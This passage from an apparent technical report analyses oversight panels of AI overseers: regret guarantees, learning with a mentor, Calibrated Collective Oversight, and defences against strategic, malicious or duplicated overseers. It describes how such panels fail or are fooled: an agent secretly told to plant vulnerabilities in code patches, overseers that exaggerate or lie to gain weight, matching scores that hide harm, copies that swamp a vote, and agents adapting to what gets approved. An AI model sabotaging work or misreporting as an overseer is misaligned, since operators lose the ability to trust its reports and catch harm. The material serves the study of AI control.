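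The commenter replied that this undermines the guarantee, because a system whose regret is 1,000 below the bound can answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly and still satisfy the bound. Christiano accepted this and said developers would need to run 1,001 trials to be sure of a good result, which would probably still be a tiny part of training.

Christiano is content with an average because the system would test whether another model is safe, by looking for inputs on which that model behaves dangerously. If the system fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests fail and developers can repeat them. That is very different from deploying a model that fails catastrophically on 10% of its inputs. But repeating tests helps only if the errors vary. The system could have an excellent average and still miss the same dangerous input every time developers run it.

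The commenter also worried that a system might use its unused allowance at any time after deployment, when human feedback could be far too slow for fast AI systems. Christiano agreed that new kinds of input would require more training data, as they would for any machine learning system, but was relatively optimistic that people could avoid the problem by breaking questions into very simple ones. In reply to a different critic, Christiano described a harder problem, in which a model fails on unfamiliar inputs by dismantling the mechanism that was supposed to correct it.

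If the operator freezes the panel's weights after 10,000 actions, the regret bound does not cover action 10,001. Relying on the old weights means assuming that future actions will resemble past ones. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) emphasizes that this assumption is unrelated to anything one can prove about an algorithm's performance on the sequence that occurred. If the operator keeps updating the weights, the guarantee continues to hold, but the weights can respond to a new kind of disaster only after the first one has happened, unless the reviewers learn about it in some other way.

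### Asking before acting

A person who knows the right answer can supply that other way. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a *mentor* what to do before it acts. Its examples include an AI doctor supervised by a human doctor and a robotic vehicle whose human driver can take over.

Plaut and colleagues also multiply payoffs, whereas ordinary online learning adds them. The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the probability of completing the whole run without one. Suppose each of 10,000 actions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The payoffs add up to 9,999 out of a possible 10,000, but their product is only about 0.37, so the chance of a catastrophe during the run is about 63%.

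*Regret* here is the mentor's probability of getting through the run safely minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want this difference to approach zero as runs get longer, which is much harder than making the average error per action approach zero. The learner learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

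A mentor's answer is useful more than once only if it also applies to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that it does, and call this *local generalization*. Suppose the mentor would take a certain action in situation *x*′. Taking that action in situation *x*, instead of the mentor's own choice for *x*, changes the risk by at most a constant *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′.

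Even with this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of actions, worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof places the situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into many small sections. Each section has its own safe action, which the learner can't infer from answers about other sections. If the learner takes a million actions and asks 1,000 questions, with 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, it has to guess in the at least 9,000 sections it never asks about, and about 450,000 of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but together the wrong guesses reduce the learner's chance of getting through safely to about 1 in 77,000.

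The task becomes possible if the learner knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn when mistakes are not catastrophic. Either of two conditions is enough:

- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right. For a class of 20 policies it is at most four, the same number as under the halving rule.
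- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, and an adversary can influence the situations only by choosing a distribution that isn't too concentrated. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations on which the class contains every combination of answers.

The algorithm runs exponential weights over the policies and updates the weights by asking the mentor questions at random times. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen in any sufficiently similar situation. The weights keep the number of disagreements with the mentor small, while the similarity check, together with local generalization, limits the risk of each disagreement.

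As the planned run gets longer, the total extra risk and the share of actions that need a question both shrink towards zero, but more slowly when it takes more numbers to describe a situation. With *n* numbers and a run of *T* actions, the extra risk is of order *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) and the share of questions is of order *T*^(−1/(4*n*+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the share of questions takes a run 64 times as long if one number is enough, and about four trillion times as long if ten are needed. A realistic description of a software command would probably need many more than ten, so the theorem shows that learning is possible in principle but doesn't make it practical for a panel of code reviewers.

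The guarantee depends on the quality of the mentor, who may be imperfect but must follow a fixed policy and answer before the action happens. A mentor who is safe on 99.99% of actions has only a 37% chance of taking 10,000 actions without an unsafe one. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost certain to avoid catastrophe over the entire run. If no such mentor is available, they suggest that it may be better to avoid the application.

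An operator could use a human expert as the mentor and the 20 reviewers as the class of policies. The theorem would then require one reviewer to agree with the expert on *every* action, a much stronger assumption than premise 4.

Local generalization is also a demanding assumption for software. The commands to delete a test database and a live one may differ only in the database's name, so the description of a situation has to place the two far apart. Plaut and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, a learner that asks only occasionally would have to avoid every mistake. They prove that this is impossible even when the class has a finite VC dimension and the adversary can choose only distributions.

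### A bound on harm itself

Overman and Bayati use a harmless fallback instead of a mentor. Their method, *Calibrated Collective Oversight*, does not try to prevent every harm. It keeps the rate of harm near a target that the operator chooses. For each task, it works as follows:

1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each action *a* a utility *U*(*a*). One of them is the fallback *a*₀, such as doing nothing.
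2. Every overseer scores every action. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and the fallback's: Δ(*a*) = |*q*₁(*a*) − *q*₁(*a*₀)| + … + |*q_N*(*a*) − *q_N*(*a*₀)|.
3. The system runs the action with the highest value of *U*(*a*) − λΔ(*a*), and chooses the fallback if there is a tie. The number λ is the *conservatism level*.
4. Once the harm *h* is known, on a scale from 0 to 1, the system adds γ(*h* − α) to λ. Here α is the target rate of harm and γ is the step size.

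Suppose a patch has a utility of 0.9 and the fallback has a utility of 0.3. Three overseers score the patch 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, and all three score the fallback 0.9. The penalty is 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the system runs the patch until λ reaches 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, then switches to the fallback.

The overseers do not have to agree on what is good, and a single overseer that detects a danger can create a penalty even when a majority vote would have overruled it. But an overseer that rates an action safer than the fallback adds to the penalty just as much as one that rates it more dangerous. Overman and Bayati adapted this measure from *attainable utility preservation*, a method for avoiding side effects that penalizes actions for changing how well an agent could pursue a range of other goals.

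With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, each harm raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005. One harm therefore offsets 19 harmless actions, so λ has no net change when exactly 5% of actions cause harm.

The update rule comes from *conformal decision theory*, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024. It requires the decision rules to be *eventually safe*, meaning that average harm stays below a safe rate if λ stays above some level for long enough. Calibrated Collective Oversight satisfies a simple version of this condition. Its safe level is the largest value of

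(*U*(*a*) − *U*(*a*₀)) / Δ(*a*)

over all situations and all actions other than the fallback. At or above that level, the penalty cancels any advantage in utility, so the system always runs the fallback, which by assumption does no harm.

The bound on harm then follows in three steps. Let *H* be the total harm after *T* actions.

1. Add up all the changes in λ. The intermediate levels cancel, or *telescope*, which leaves λ_*T* − λ₀ = γ(*H* − α*T*). Therefore *H* = α*T* + (λ_*T* − λ₀)/γ.
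2. If λ is at or above the safe level, no harm occurs, so λ cannot rise. If it is below, one update can raise it by at most γ. As long as λ starts no higher than the safe level plus γ, it never exceeds that value.
3. Putting this limit into the first equation gives *H* ≤ α*T* + (λ_safe − λ₀)/γ + 1.

With a target of 5%, a step size of 0.1, a safe level of 5 and a starting level of 0, the last two terms come to 5/0.1 + 1 = 51. The system can therefore cause at most 51 harms beyond the target rate, however long it runs, which allows up to 551 harms in 10,000 actions or 50,051 in a million. Early on, the 51 can make up most of the total. If a harmful action is always available, with a penalty of 1 and a utility 5 higher than the fallback's, the system takes it 53 times in a row before λ is high enough to stop it.

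This bound limits the harm itself, not the system's harm relative to the best overseer, so a system that fails along with its overseers cannot satisfy it. The bound can make the agent less useful, because bad overseers may leave it running the fallback most of the time.

Delayed outcomes loosen the bound relatively little. If each outcome arrives at most 99 actions late, the bound increases by 99 harms, however long the run. Reporting errors matter more. Random errors that average out to zero affect the rate less as the run gets longer, but the effect of a consistent bias remains. If auditors miss a random 20% of harms, λ responds only to the other 80%, and a 5% target can mean a true rate of 6.25%.

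The method can increase the risk of a rare disaster by lowering λ before one becomes possible. Suppose the operator starts λ at the safe level of 5, where the system always runs the fallback. After 1,000 harmless actions, λ has fallen to 0 and the system ignores the overseers, so they can't prevent a disaster if the first opportunity for one comes then. A single disaster in 10,000 actions is also far below a 5% target.

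Setting the target to zero prevents the relaxation, because λ then never falls. Total harm over any run in the example is at most 51, but 51 irreversible harms are still far too many. Also starting λ at the safe level would prevent all harm, but the agent would only ever use the fallback. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend monitoring individual actions for those.

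### When no overseer notices a difference

The penalty works only if the overseers score harmful actions differently from the fallback. Suppose a harmful patch has a utility of 0.9, the fallback has 0.3, and all ten overseers give both a score of 0.8. The penalty is zero, so the patch beats the fallback at every value of λ, and the system can run it each time the agent proposes it. Each harm raises λ, which doesn't stop the patch but makes the system reject other, possibly harmless, actions that the overseers score differently from the fallback.

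The proof excludes this case by assuming that Δ(*a*) is above zero for every action except the fallback. Without that assumption, the safe level in the example would be 0.6 divided by zero, so no finite level would be safe. Overseers with a shared blind spot can violate the assumption by accident, and dishonest ones can do so by giving matching scores on purpose.

If the penalty for harmful actions is too small, the guarantee can be nearly useless. Overman and Bayati show that a level of *B*/κ is safe if every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ and no action's utility exceeds the fallback's by more than *B*. Harmless actions may have a penalty of zero. With *B* = 1, a step size of 0.1 and a starting level of 0, the guarantee allows up to 21 harms beyond the target rate for κ = 0.5, 101 for κ = 0.1 and 1,001 for κ = 0.01. A run of 1,000 actions would stay within the last bound even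 if every action were harmful.

An operator can check for this problem before deployment by having the overseers score known harmful actions alongside the fallback, but the check covers only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to include.

### Tests on code and in a text game

Overman and Bayati's coding experiment used 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches. The thorough one took 9 to 12 rounds of tool use, the medium one 5 to 8, and the minimal one, which served as the fallback, 1 to 4. The agent had a 50% chance of receiving a secret instruction to plant a vulnerability in the thorough patch. Another model had designed each vulnerability to look like a plausible coding choice.

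The ten overseers were calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. Each received the patch and four of the project's files, but no information about what kind of vulnerability to expect, and rated the patch from 1 to 10. A patch's utility depended only on how many rounds of work went into it. The step size was 0.3.

The last column of the table gives a comparison without overseers. It shows the expected share of issues solved by choosing the thorough patch for a random subset of issues and the minimal patch for the rest, with the subset sized to give the same sabotage rate.

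| | Sabotaged | Solved | Solved by random choice at the same sabotage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

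The method kept sabotage close to the target or below it, as the theory predicts. But it solved only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points more of the 300 issues than the random choice would, or about one to four issues. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that the method controls the harm rate than that the overseers can tell sabotaged patches from clean ones. In further tests, the sabotage rate followed the target with one to ten overseers, and four different fallbacks all gave rates within 1.1 percentage points of it. Overman and Bayati computed the results for every target from one set of saved patches and scores, so the agent could not adapt as the level of conservatism changed.

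The second experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five Haiku overseers each watched for one kind of problem: harm, dishonesty, unfairness, or damage to people's autonomy or trust. The loss counted only avoidable violations, meaning those beyond the minimum among the available actions. The step size was 0.1, and λ started at 0. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, one of the two games tested, the averages over ten runs of 100 steps were:

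| | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 5% target, the violation rate was slightly too high. Overman and Bayati attribute this to the short runs. Over 100 steps, the early excess of harms has little time to average out. The overseers seem to have been more useful here than in the coding test. At the 15% target, the agent earned as much as it did without oversight, whereas a random mixture of the two extremes with the same violation rate would have earned about 46. The reported uncertainty in the rewards is large, between about 7 and 13 points.

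The game also gave the method information that few operators have, a violation count for every available action before the agent chooses. The method needed these counts because the games have no "do nothing" option, so Overman and Bayati defined the fallback at each step as the available action with the fewest violations. An operator with such counts could rule out every action with an avoidable violation, without using the five overseers or waiting for harm.

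## Overseers that misreport

A regret guarantee does not require honest overseers, but it compares the aggregator with what the overseers *reported*. Premise 3 assumes that this comparison stays meaningful when overseers react to the aggregator. A *strategic* overseer misreports to gain weight, so its record may understate what it knows. A *malicious* overseer misreports to raise the aggregator's loss, and it may keep a good record so that its lies do more damage.

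### Why exaggeration can pay

Suppose two overseers with equal weight each give a probability that an action is harmful, and the loss is the squared error. An overseer that minimizes its own expected squared error reports its actual estimate, but one that is trying to gain influence will instead maximize its share of the total weight.

Let this overseer believe that the chance of harm is 80%, while its rival reports 50%. The learning rate is 5, far higher than usual, to make the effect easy to see. After one action, exponential weights gives the overseer these shares:

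| Report | Share if harmful | Share if harmless | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 74.1% | 12.5% | 61.8% |
| 95% | 77.5% | 3.7% | 62.7% |

The exaggerated report has a higher expected squared error than the honest one, 0.1825 instead of 0.16, yet it gives the overseer more weight. If the action turns out to be harmless, the overseer loses most of its share of the weight even with an honest report, so exaggerating loses it only a little more.

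This kind of distortion can change decisions. The operator in the earlier market example blocks an action when the chance of harm is above about 4.8%. If the overseer believes the chance is 10%, its best report in this setting is about 1.7%, and an aggregator that follows that report allows an action the operator would want to block.

Yes-or-no votes have the same problem. Suppose the 20 reviewers have equal weight, each error halves a reviewer's weight, and 19 reviewers vote to block an action. Reviewer 7 thinks the action has a 60% chance of being harmful. If it votes to block, its share of the total weight stays at 5% whatever happens. If it votes to allow, its share rises to 9.5% if the action is harmless and falls to 2.6% if it is harmful, for an average of 5.3%. Voting to allow raises reviewer 7's expected share whenever it thinks there is more than a 35% chance that the others are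 wrong. At the usual learning rate of 0.049, this threshold is 49%, so the incentive to misreport almost disappears.

At the other extreme, an unlimited learning rate turns exponential weights into a contest that the overseer with the best record wins outright. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 50%. Alice predicts 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice is the best forecaster, but Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. To have a chance of winning, she has to make a prediction more extreme than theirs, such as 0% or 100%. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, admitted to skewing predictions.

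The choice of loss also matters. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study the absolute error, the distance between the reported probability and the outcome. With this loss, an expert that believes 49% does best to report 0%. If a second expert is certain of the event and reports 100%, the average report is 50%, although the average belief is 74.5%. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under mild technical conditions, no rule can make regret per action against the experts' true beliefs shrink to zero with this loss. The long-run loss of their best randomized rule can be up to 2.62 times that of the best expert.

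An earlier model assumes that experts care about the size of their weight, in which case the standard update with squared error makes honesty optimal. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that doubling every expert's weight gives nobody more influence. They assume instead that experts care about their share of the total weight, and under that assumption squared error alone does not make honesty optimal.

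### Rules that reward honesty

Freeman and colleagues' remedy treats the shares as money in a betting pool. After each action, overseer *i*'s share π*ᵢ* becomes

π*ᵢ* × (1 − η(*ℓᵢ* − *ℓ̄*)),

where *ℓᵢ* is its loss on that action and *ℓ̄* is the average loss, weighted by the overseers' shares. Each overseer in effect stakes a fraction η of its share, and it gains if its loss is below average. Staking everything would be risky, since an overseer could lose most of its share on one bad prediction and take a long time to recover.

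Under the betting rule, the new shares automatically add up to 1. Exponential weights has to divide by the total weight, and this division lets an overseer raise its expected share by exaggerating. Under the betting rule, an overseer's new share falls linearly as its loss rises, so the report with the lowest expected loss also gives the highest expected share. With η = 0.5, the overseer in the two-forecaster example expects a share of 51.1% if it reports 80% and 50.8% if it reports 95%. A reviewer that casts yes-or-no votes likewise maximizes its expected share by voting for the verdict it thinks is more likely to be right.

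The regret proof follows the best overseer's share. That share starts at 1/*N*, changes by the factor above after each action, and can never exceed 1. Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 − *x*) ≥ −*x* − *x*² for *x* up to ½, gives

regret ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*.

With the best η, this bound is 2√(*T* ln *N*), or about 346 for 20 reviewers and 10,000 actions. The bound for exponential weights was 122, but it measured regret against the overseers' reports, which can differ from their beliefs. Under the betting rule, overseers who look only one action ahead report what they believe.

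Freeman and colleagues tested the betting rule on people's forecasts of 267 American football games. Its regret was almost the same as that of the standard multiplicative rule it resembles. Exponential weights did better than both, as theory predicts for squared error. Every rule received the same forecasts, so the test measured how much regret the betting rule adds when nobody changes their reports, but not any benefit from greater honesty.

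Overseers that look further ahead can still gain by misreporting, because how much they can win later depends on the share they hold then. Freeman and colleagues give an example in which an expert that believes an event is 70% likely gains a negligible amount over two rounds by reporting 69.9%. They do not know whether larger gains are possible.

Freeman and colleagues also describe a lottery that makes honesty optimal for overseers however far ahead they plan. For each past action, one overseer wins a point at random, with better odds for more accurate overseers, and the aggregator follows whoever has the most points. The lottery wastes much of the information in the overseers' track records. Frongillo and colleagues examine the contest that inspired it, and in their worst case one forecaster is perfect while all the others are always wrong. With 20 forecasters, the perfect one wins only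 10% of the points on average, and each of the others wins just under 5%. Freeman and colleagues have no regret bound for their lottery, and they expect the betting rule to work better in practice even for overseers who plan far ahead.

Frongillo and colleagues show that an operator may not need a new rule at all. They study follow the regularized leader, the class of rules that includes exponential weights, with squared error as the loss. If the learning rate η of exponential weights is below ¼, any report more than 4η away from an overseer's belief is *strictly dominated*, meaning that some other report gives it more expected influence whatever the others report. This also holds for overseers that care about their influence far into the future. A regret bound against true beliefs follows in three steps:

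1. Regret against the reports is at most 2η*T* + (ln *N*)/η.
2. Each report is within 4η of the belief, and squared error changes at most twice as fast as the report. Reported and true losses therefore differ by at most 8η per action.
3. Regret against the beliefs is then at most 10η*T* + (ln *N*)/η, and the best η makes this 2√(10*T* ln *N*).

In the running example, with a learning rate of 0.0055, the bound is about 1,095 and reports are within 2.2 percentage points of beliefs. At the usual rate of 0.049, the theorem only guarantees that reports are within 20 points, but the actual distortion can be much smaller. For example, if an overseer with 5% of the weight believes the probability is 80% and the others all report 50%, its best report at this rate is about 80.4%.

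The proof treats the other overseers' reports as fixed, so it doesn't cover an overseer that anticipates how the others will respond. Frongillo and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to this case. Their argument also fails for the penalty on squared weights, and Freeman and colleagues give an example in which online gradient descent rewards a misreport.

### Consulting one overseer or several

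Honesty is harder to reward when the operator consults only one overseer per action. The usual correction divides the observed loss by the probability of having consulted that overseer, and the result can be large enough to make a share in the betting rule negative. Freeman and colleagues prevent this by sometimes choosing an overseer uniformly at random. Their regret bound grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3) and is about 9,150 in the running example, where it guarantees almost nothing.

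Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, prove that no choice of settings brings that rule's worst-case regret below order *T*^(2/3). A small correction to the estimated losses reduces it to order √(*NT* ln *N*). They also give a rule that uses the observed losses directly, without dividing by probabilities. Its regret bound is still about 4,050 for 10,000 actions. For ten million actions, the bound is 1.6% of the number of actions, compared with 9.2% for Freeman and colleagues' rule.

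An operator may also want to choose several overseers at once. With 20 reviewers, there are 15,504 possible groups of five, and treating each group as a separate expert would make the betting rule slow. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, propose two faster methods for choosing *m* of *N* experts:

- *Adding noise.* The aggregator adds random noise to each expert's total loss and picks the *m* lowest results. With a suitable noise distribution, such as the Laplace distribution, this is approximately honest. For five of 20 reviewers and 10,000 actions, the best report is within about 2.4 percentage points of the belief. Regret in the average loss of the chosen group is of order √(*T* ln(*N*/*m*)).
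- *Choosing one at a time.* The aggregator runs *m* copies of the betting rule, and each copy picks one expert. Honesty is exactly optimal for experts that look one round ahead, but regret is of order √(*mT* ln *N*) + *m* ln *N*.

Choosing overseers one at a time also works when a group gets credit if any member is right, such as when one correct alarm is enough to stop an action. The guarantee is then weaker, because in the worst case the aggregator may reach only about 63% of the best group's score, before subtracting regret. On forecasts of 284 football games, the two methods had similar regret when average loss was the measure.

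### Does a trained overseer want influence?

Pollsters have a reason to care about their ratings. Roughgarden and Schrijvers use the example of FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined election polls and published ratings of the pollsters, where a low rating could lose a pollster future business. An AI overseer has no business to lose, and if a developer trains it to minimize squared error on labeled actions and then freezes it, it was never rewarded for gaining weight in a later panel.

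But selection can favor exaggeration even if no overseer plans it. If an operator regularly replaces the reviewers with the least weight, or a developer keeps adjusting a reviewer's instructions until its weight rises, they will tend to keep the reporting styles that earn weight. A company that sells overseers may also have a commercial reason to seek influence for its product, as a pollster does.

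There is little evidence on how often this happens. The football experiments used human forecasts, so they don't show how AI overseers respond to incentives. The language models in Todasco's betting experiment did not reliably choose the stakes a calculating gambler would. This is weak evidence that a model without special training would not find the best exaggeration either, though further training on the weights could change that.

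An operator can avoid creating the incentive to misreport by training and selecting overseers on a proper score, such as squared error, and never on their weight in the panel. To check for strategic reporting, the operator can show an overseer the same actions under different descriptions of how the panel assigns weight. An honest overseer should report the same probabilities each time.

### A liar that knows the truth

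A malicious overseer is willing to lose weight if this raises the aggregator's loss. *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) analyses the simplest case, with one honest and one malicious overseer that start with equal weight. The honest overseer is right with probability μ on each action, independently of the past. The malicious overseer always knows the right answer, μ and the full history. The aggregator uses exponential weights with a fixed learning rate.

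If *p* is the liar's current share of the weight, each action has one of four results, where the loss is the probability that the aggregator errs:

| | Honest overseer is right | Honest overseer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Liar tells the truth | Loss 0, shares unchanged | Loss 1 − *p*, liar's share rises |
| Liar lies | Loss *p*, liar's share falls | Loss 1, shares unchanged |

The lying overseer gains most when the honest overseer is also wrong, because the aggregator is then certain to err and the liar's share stays the same. When the honest overseer is right, the liar loses part of its share by lying.

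A liar that has to choose all its answers in advance can't raise the average loss in the long run. Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* that this loss approaches 1 − μ, the average loss of the honest overseer alone. Lying every time is close to the liar's best plan. If each error halves an overseer's weight, this plan adds only about 1.3 errors in total, because the liar's share of the total weight quickly approaches zero.

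Etesami and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is not very robust, since a naive liar does almost as much damage as a sophisticated one. But their result also means that neither liar does lasting damage on average, as long as it commits in advance.

A liar that adapts to its current share can do better. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that it can keep the average loss above 1 − μ forever, but cannot push it above 1 − μ² in the long run. For the lower limit, they consider a liar that lies when its share is ρ and tells the truth when its share has fallen to the next lower level, ρ′. The average loss is then

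1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − ρ′).

If μ = 0.9 and the weight factor is ½, the honest overseer alone has an average loss of 0.10. The liar's share is ½ for 10% of the time, when the average loss is 0.55, and ⅓ for the other 90%, when the average loss is about 0.067. The overall average loss is 0.115, which means about 150 more errors in 10,000 actions than with the honest overseer alone.

This does not contradict the regret theorem. With a factor of ½, the fixed-rate bound is 1.386 times the best overseer's loss in the long run, so it allows an average loss of up to about 0.139. This is a stricter limit than 1 − μ², which is 0.19. The liar works within the slack that a fixed learning rate leaves. With a milder factor there is less slack, and the liar can do less:

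| Factor β per error | Liar can force at least | Fixed-rate bound allows at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.5% | 13.9% |
| 0.9 | 10.24% | 10.54% |
| 0.99 | 10.02% | 10.05% |

These are long-run rates, so they leave out the cost of finding the honest overseer at the start, which is larger for mild factors.

### Why a falling learning rate helps

The liar's extra damage is proportional to ρ − ρ′, the drop in its share after a lie that the honest overseer contradicts. This drop shrinks towards zero if the learning rate falls towards zero as the run gets longer. Bayraktar and colleagues use a rate of √(8 ln 2 / *t*) after *t* actions and conclude that the long-run loss returns to 1 − μ. The regret bound they cite allows about 118 extra errors in 10,000 actions and about 3,700 in ten million, so the extra loss per action shrinks towards zero whatever the liar does.

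This result depends on how the aggregator applies the falling rate. The bound comes from the textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, where the aggregator uses the current rate to recalculate each overseer's weight from its total loss, so all past errors count equally. Bayraktar and colleagues print an update that applies the current rate only to the latest loss. Late errors then count for less than early ones, and the guarantee fails.

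Suppose the honest overseer is right 90% of the time, and the liar tells the truth about the first 8,100 actions and lies about the last 1,900. With the printed update, the honest overseer's early errors count so heavily that the liar keeps most of the weight almost to the end, and the aggregator makes nearly 1,900 errors. If the weights depend on total loss instead, the liar no longer has the most weight after about 900 lies, and the aggregator makes about 1,000 errors, roughly as many as the honest overseer.

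Even the correct version can't stop an overseer with a perfect record from lying once, about a ruinous action. Only premise 2 rules out the resulting loss.

### What an overseer's record means

In Bayraktar and colleagues' model, the honest overseer's accuracy doesn't depend on the aggregator, so an operator who had followed that overseer from the start would have had the same average loss as in its record, 0.10.

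The liar's record, by contrast, doesn't show what the average loss would have been if the operator had followed the liar alone. In the worked case, the liar lies on 10% of actions, so its average loss is also 0.10. But it tells the truth on the other 90% only to regain weight. If the operator had followed it alone, it would have had no weight to regain and could have lied every time, for an average loss of 1.

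Policy regret, the measure that Arora and colleagues proposed, takes this into account. Let *a*ₜ be the overseer that the aggregator follows on action *t*, and let *f*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ) be the resulting loss, including everyone's reactions to the earlier choices. Ordinary regret compares this loss with

*f*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *i*),

which changes only the current choice to overseer *i*. Policy regret compares it with

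*f*ₜ(*i*, …, *i*),

the loss if the aggregator had followed overseer *i* from the beginning. In both cases the losses are added up over the run, and the comparison is with the best *i*.

The guarantees for strategic overseers lie in between. They measure regret against the losses of an overseer's true beliefs instead of its reports. In the two-forecaster example, exaggeration adds 0.0225 to the overseer's expected squared error on each action, or 225 over 10,000 similar actions. Regret against the reports leaves out this added error. But the guarantees take the beliefs and the sequence of actions as given, even if different decisions would have changed them.

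Policy regret is also much harder to keep small, even with Arora and colleagues' method of staying with each choice for a batch of actions. When the aggregator sees only the loss of the reviewer it follows, the standard regret bound is √(2*JN* ln *N*) for *J* batches and *N* reviewers. If the overseers react to the aggregator's last five decisions, combining this bound with the batching method limits policy regret to about 6,100 for 20 reviewers and 10,000 actions. For ten million actions, the limit is about 7% of the number of actions.

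An operator doesn't need this weaker guarantee if at least one accurate overseer judges each action on its own merits and the software agent doesn't adapt to the panel's decisions. The operator would then have had that overseer's recorded losses by following it alone, even if other overseers lie. Hiding the weights, past decisions and other verdicts from the overseers helps meet the first condition. The agent is harder to control because it may learn which requests are approved and change what it proposes. Even an honest overseer that caught 90% of harmful actions in tests may then catch a much smaller share.

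## Copies and coalitions of dishonest overseers

Anyone with access to an AI overseer can run a hundred copies of it. Suppose the developer of reviewer 13 enters 100 copies of it in the panel instead of one, and all of them lie. The panel now has 119 members, and the copies decide every action under a majority vote. Under exponential weights with equal starting weights, the copies begin with 84% of the total weight, compared with 5% for a single reviewer in the original panel.

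The regret bound rises only from 122 to 155, because it depends on the logarithm of the panel's size. If the copies lie about every action and the other 19 reviewers are always right, the aggregator makes about 38 errors on average at the usual learning rate before the copies' weight becomes negligible. A single liar would cause about 1 error, and a million copies about 223. This slow growth is reassuring as long as no single error is ruinous and each outcome is known immediately. But an aggregator that always sides with the group that has more weight would follow the copies on the first 34 actions, whatever those actions are. If the operator audits only 5% of actions and adjusts the learning rate to match, the average rises from about 38 errors to about 176.

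### Starting weights by origin

The operator can correct the starting weights by assigning them to *origins*, such as the company or base model behind a reviewer, and dividing each origin's share among its reviewers. With 20 origins, the 100 copies together start with 5% of the weight, or 0.05% each. As long as the copies vote alike, they have exactly the influence of one reviewer.

The regret bound against reviewer 7 stays at 122 because it depends only on that reviewer's starting share, which is still 5%. The rule disadvantages a company that honestly enters 100 different reviewers. The best of them starts with a share of 0.05%, so the bound against it is about 216 at the usual learning rate.

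An operator who picked the 20 reviewers knows where they come from. But in an open marketplace for overseers, a developer could register under many names, or retrain a public model slightly and present each version as a new overseer. Security researchers call such false identities *sybils*.

A reviewer can also escape its record by taking a new name. Suppose every newcomer gets 5% of the total weight. A reviewer that lies once, leaves and returns under another name, and repeats this on every action, causes 0.05 errors per action on average, or 500 over 10,000 actions. If it had kept its name, it would have caused about 1 error in total.

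### The Influence Limiter

*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) proposed a rule for recommender systems, where sellers have a motive to create false accounts that praise their products. The rule limits the *damage* a group of accounts can do, meaning how much they can increase the total prediction error. Regret also includes the loss from ignoring good advice, which Resnick and Sami treat as a separate and less urgent problem, since attackers who can do little damage have no reason to attack.

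The operator chooses *n*, the number of false identities to guard against, and *c*, the total damage to tolerate. For a panel that estimates the chance of harm, with squared error as the loss, the rule can work as follows:

1. Each reviewer starts with a credit of *c*/*n*.
2. The reviewers report one after another. Each report moves the current estimate part of the way towards the reported probability. The fraction is the reviewer's credit, or 1 if the credit is larger.
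3. Once the outcome is known, the operator compares the loss just before each report with the loss just after it. The reviewer gains credit if its report lowered the loss and loses credit if it raised it.

As in Hanson's market, a reviewer is scored only on how it changed the estimate. Suppose *c* is 10 and *n* is 100, so a new reviewer has a credit of 0.1. The estimate is 0.5 and the reviewer reports 0.9, which moves the estimate to 0.54. If the action is harmful, the squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.21 and the reviewer's credit rises to 0.138. If it is harmless, the error rises to about 0.29 and the credit falls to 0.058.

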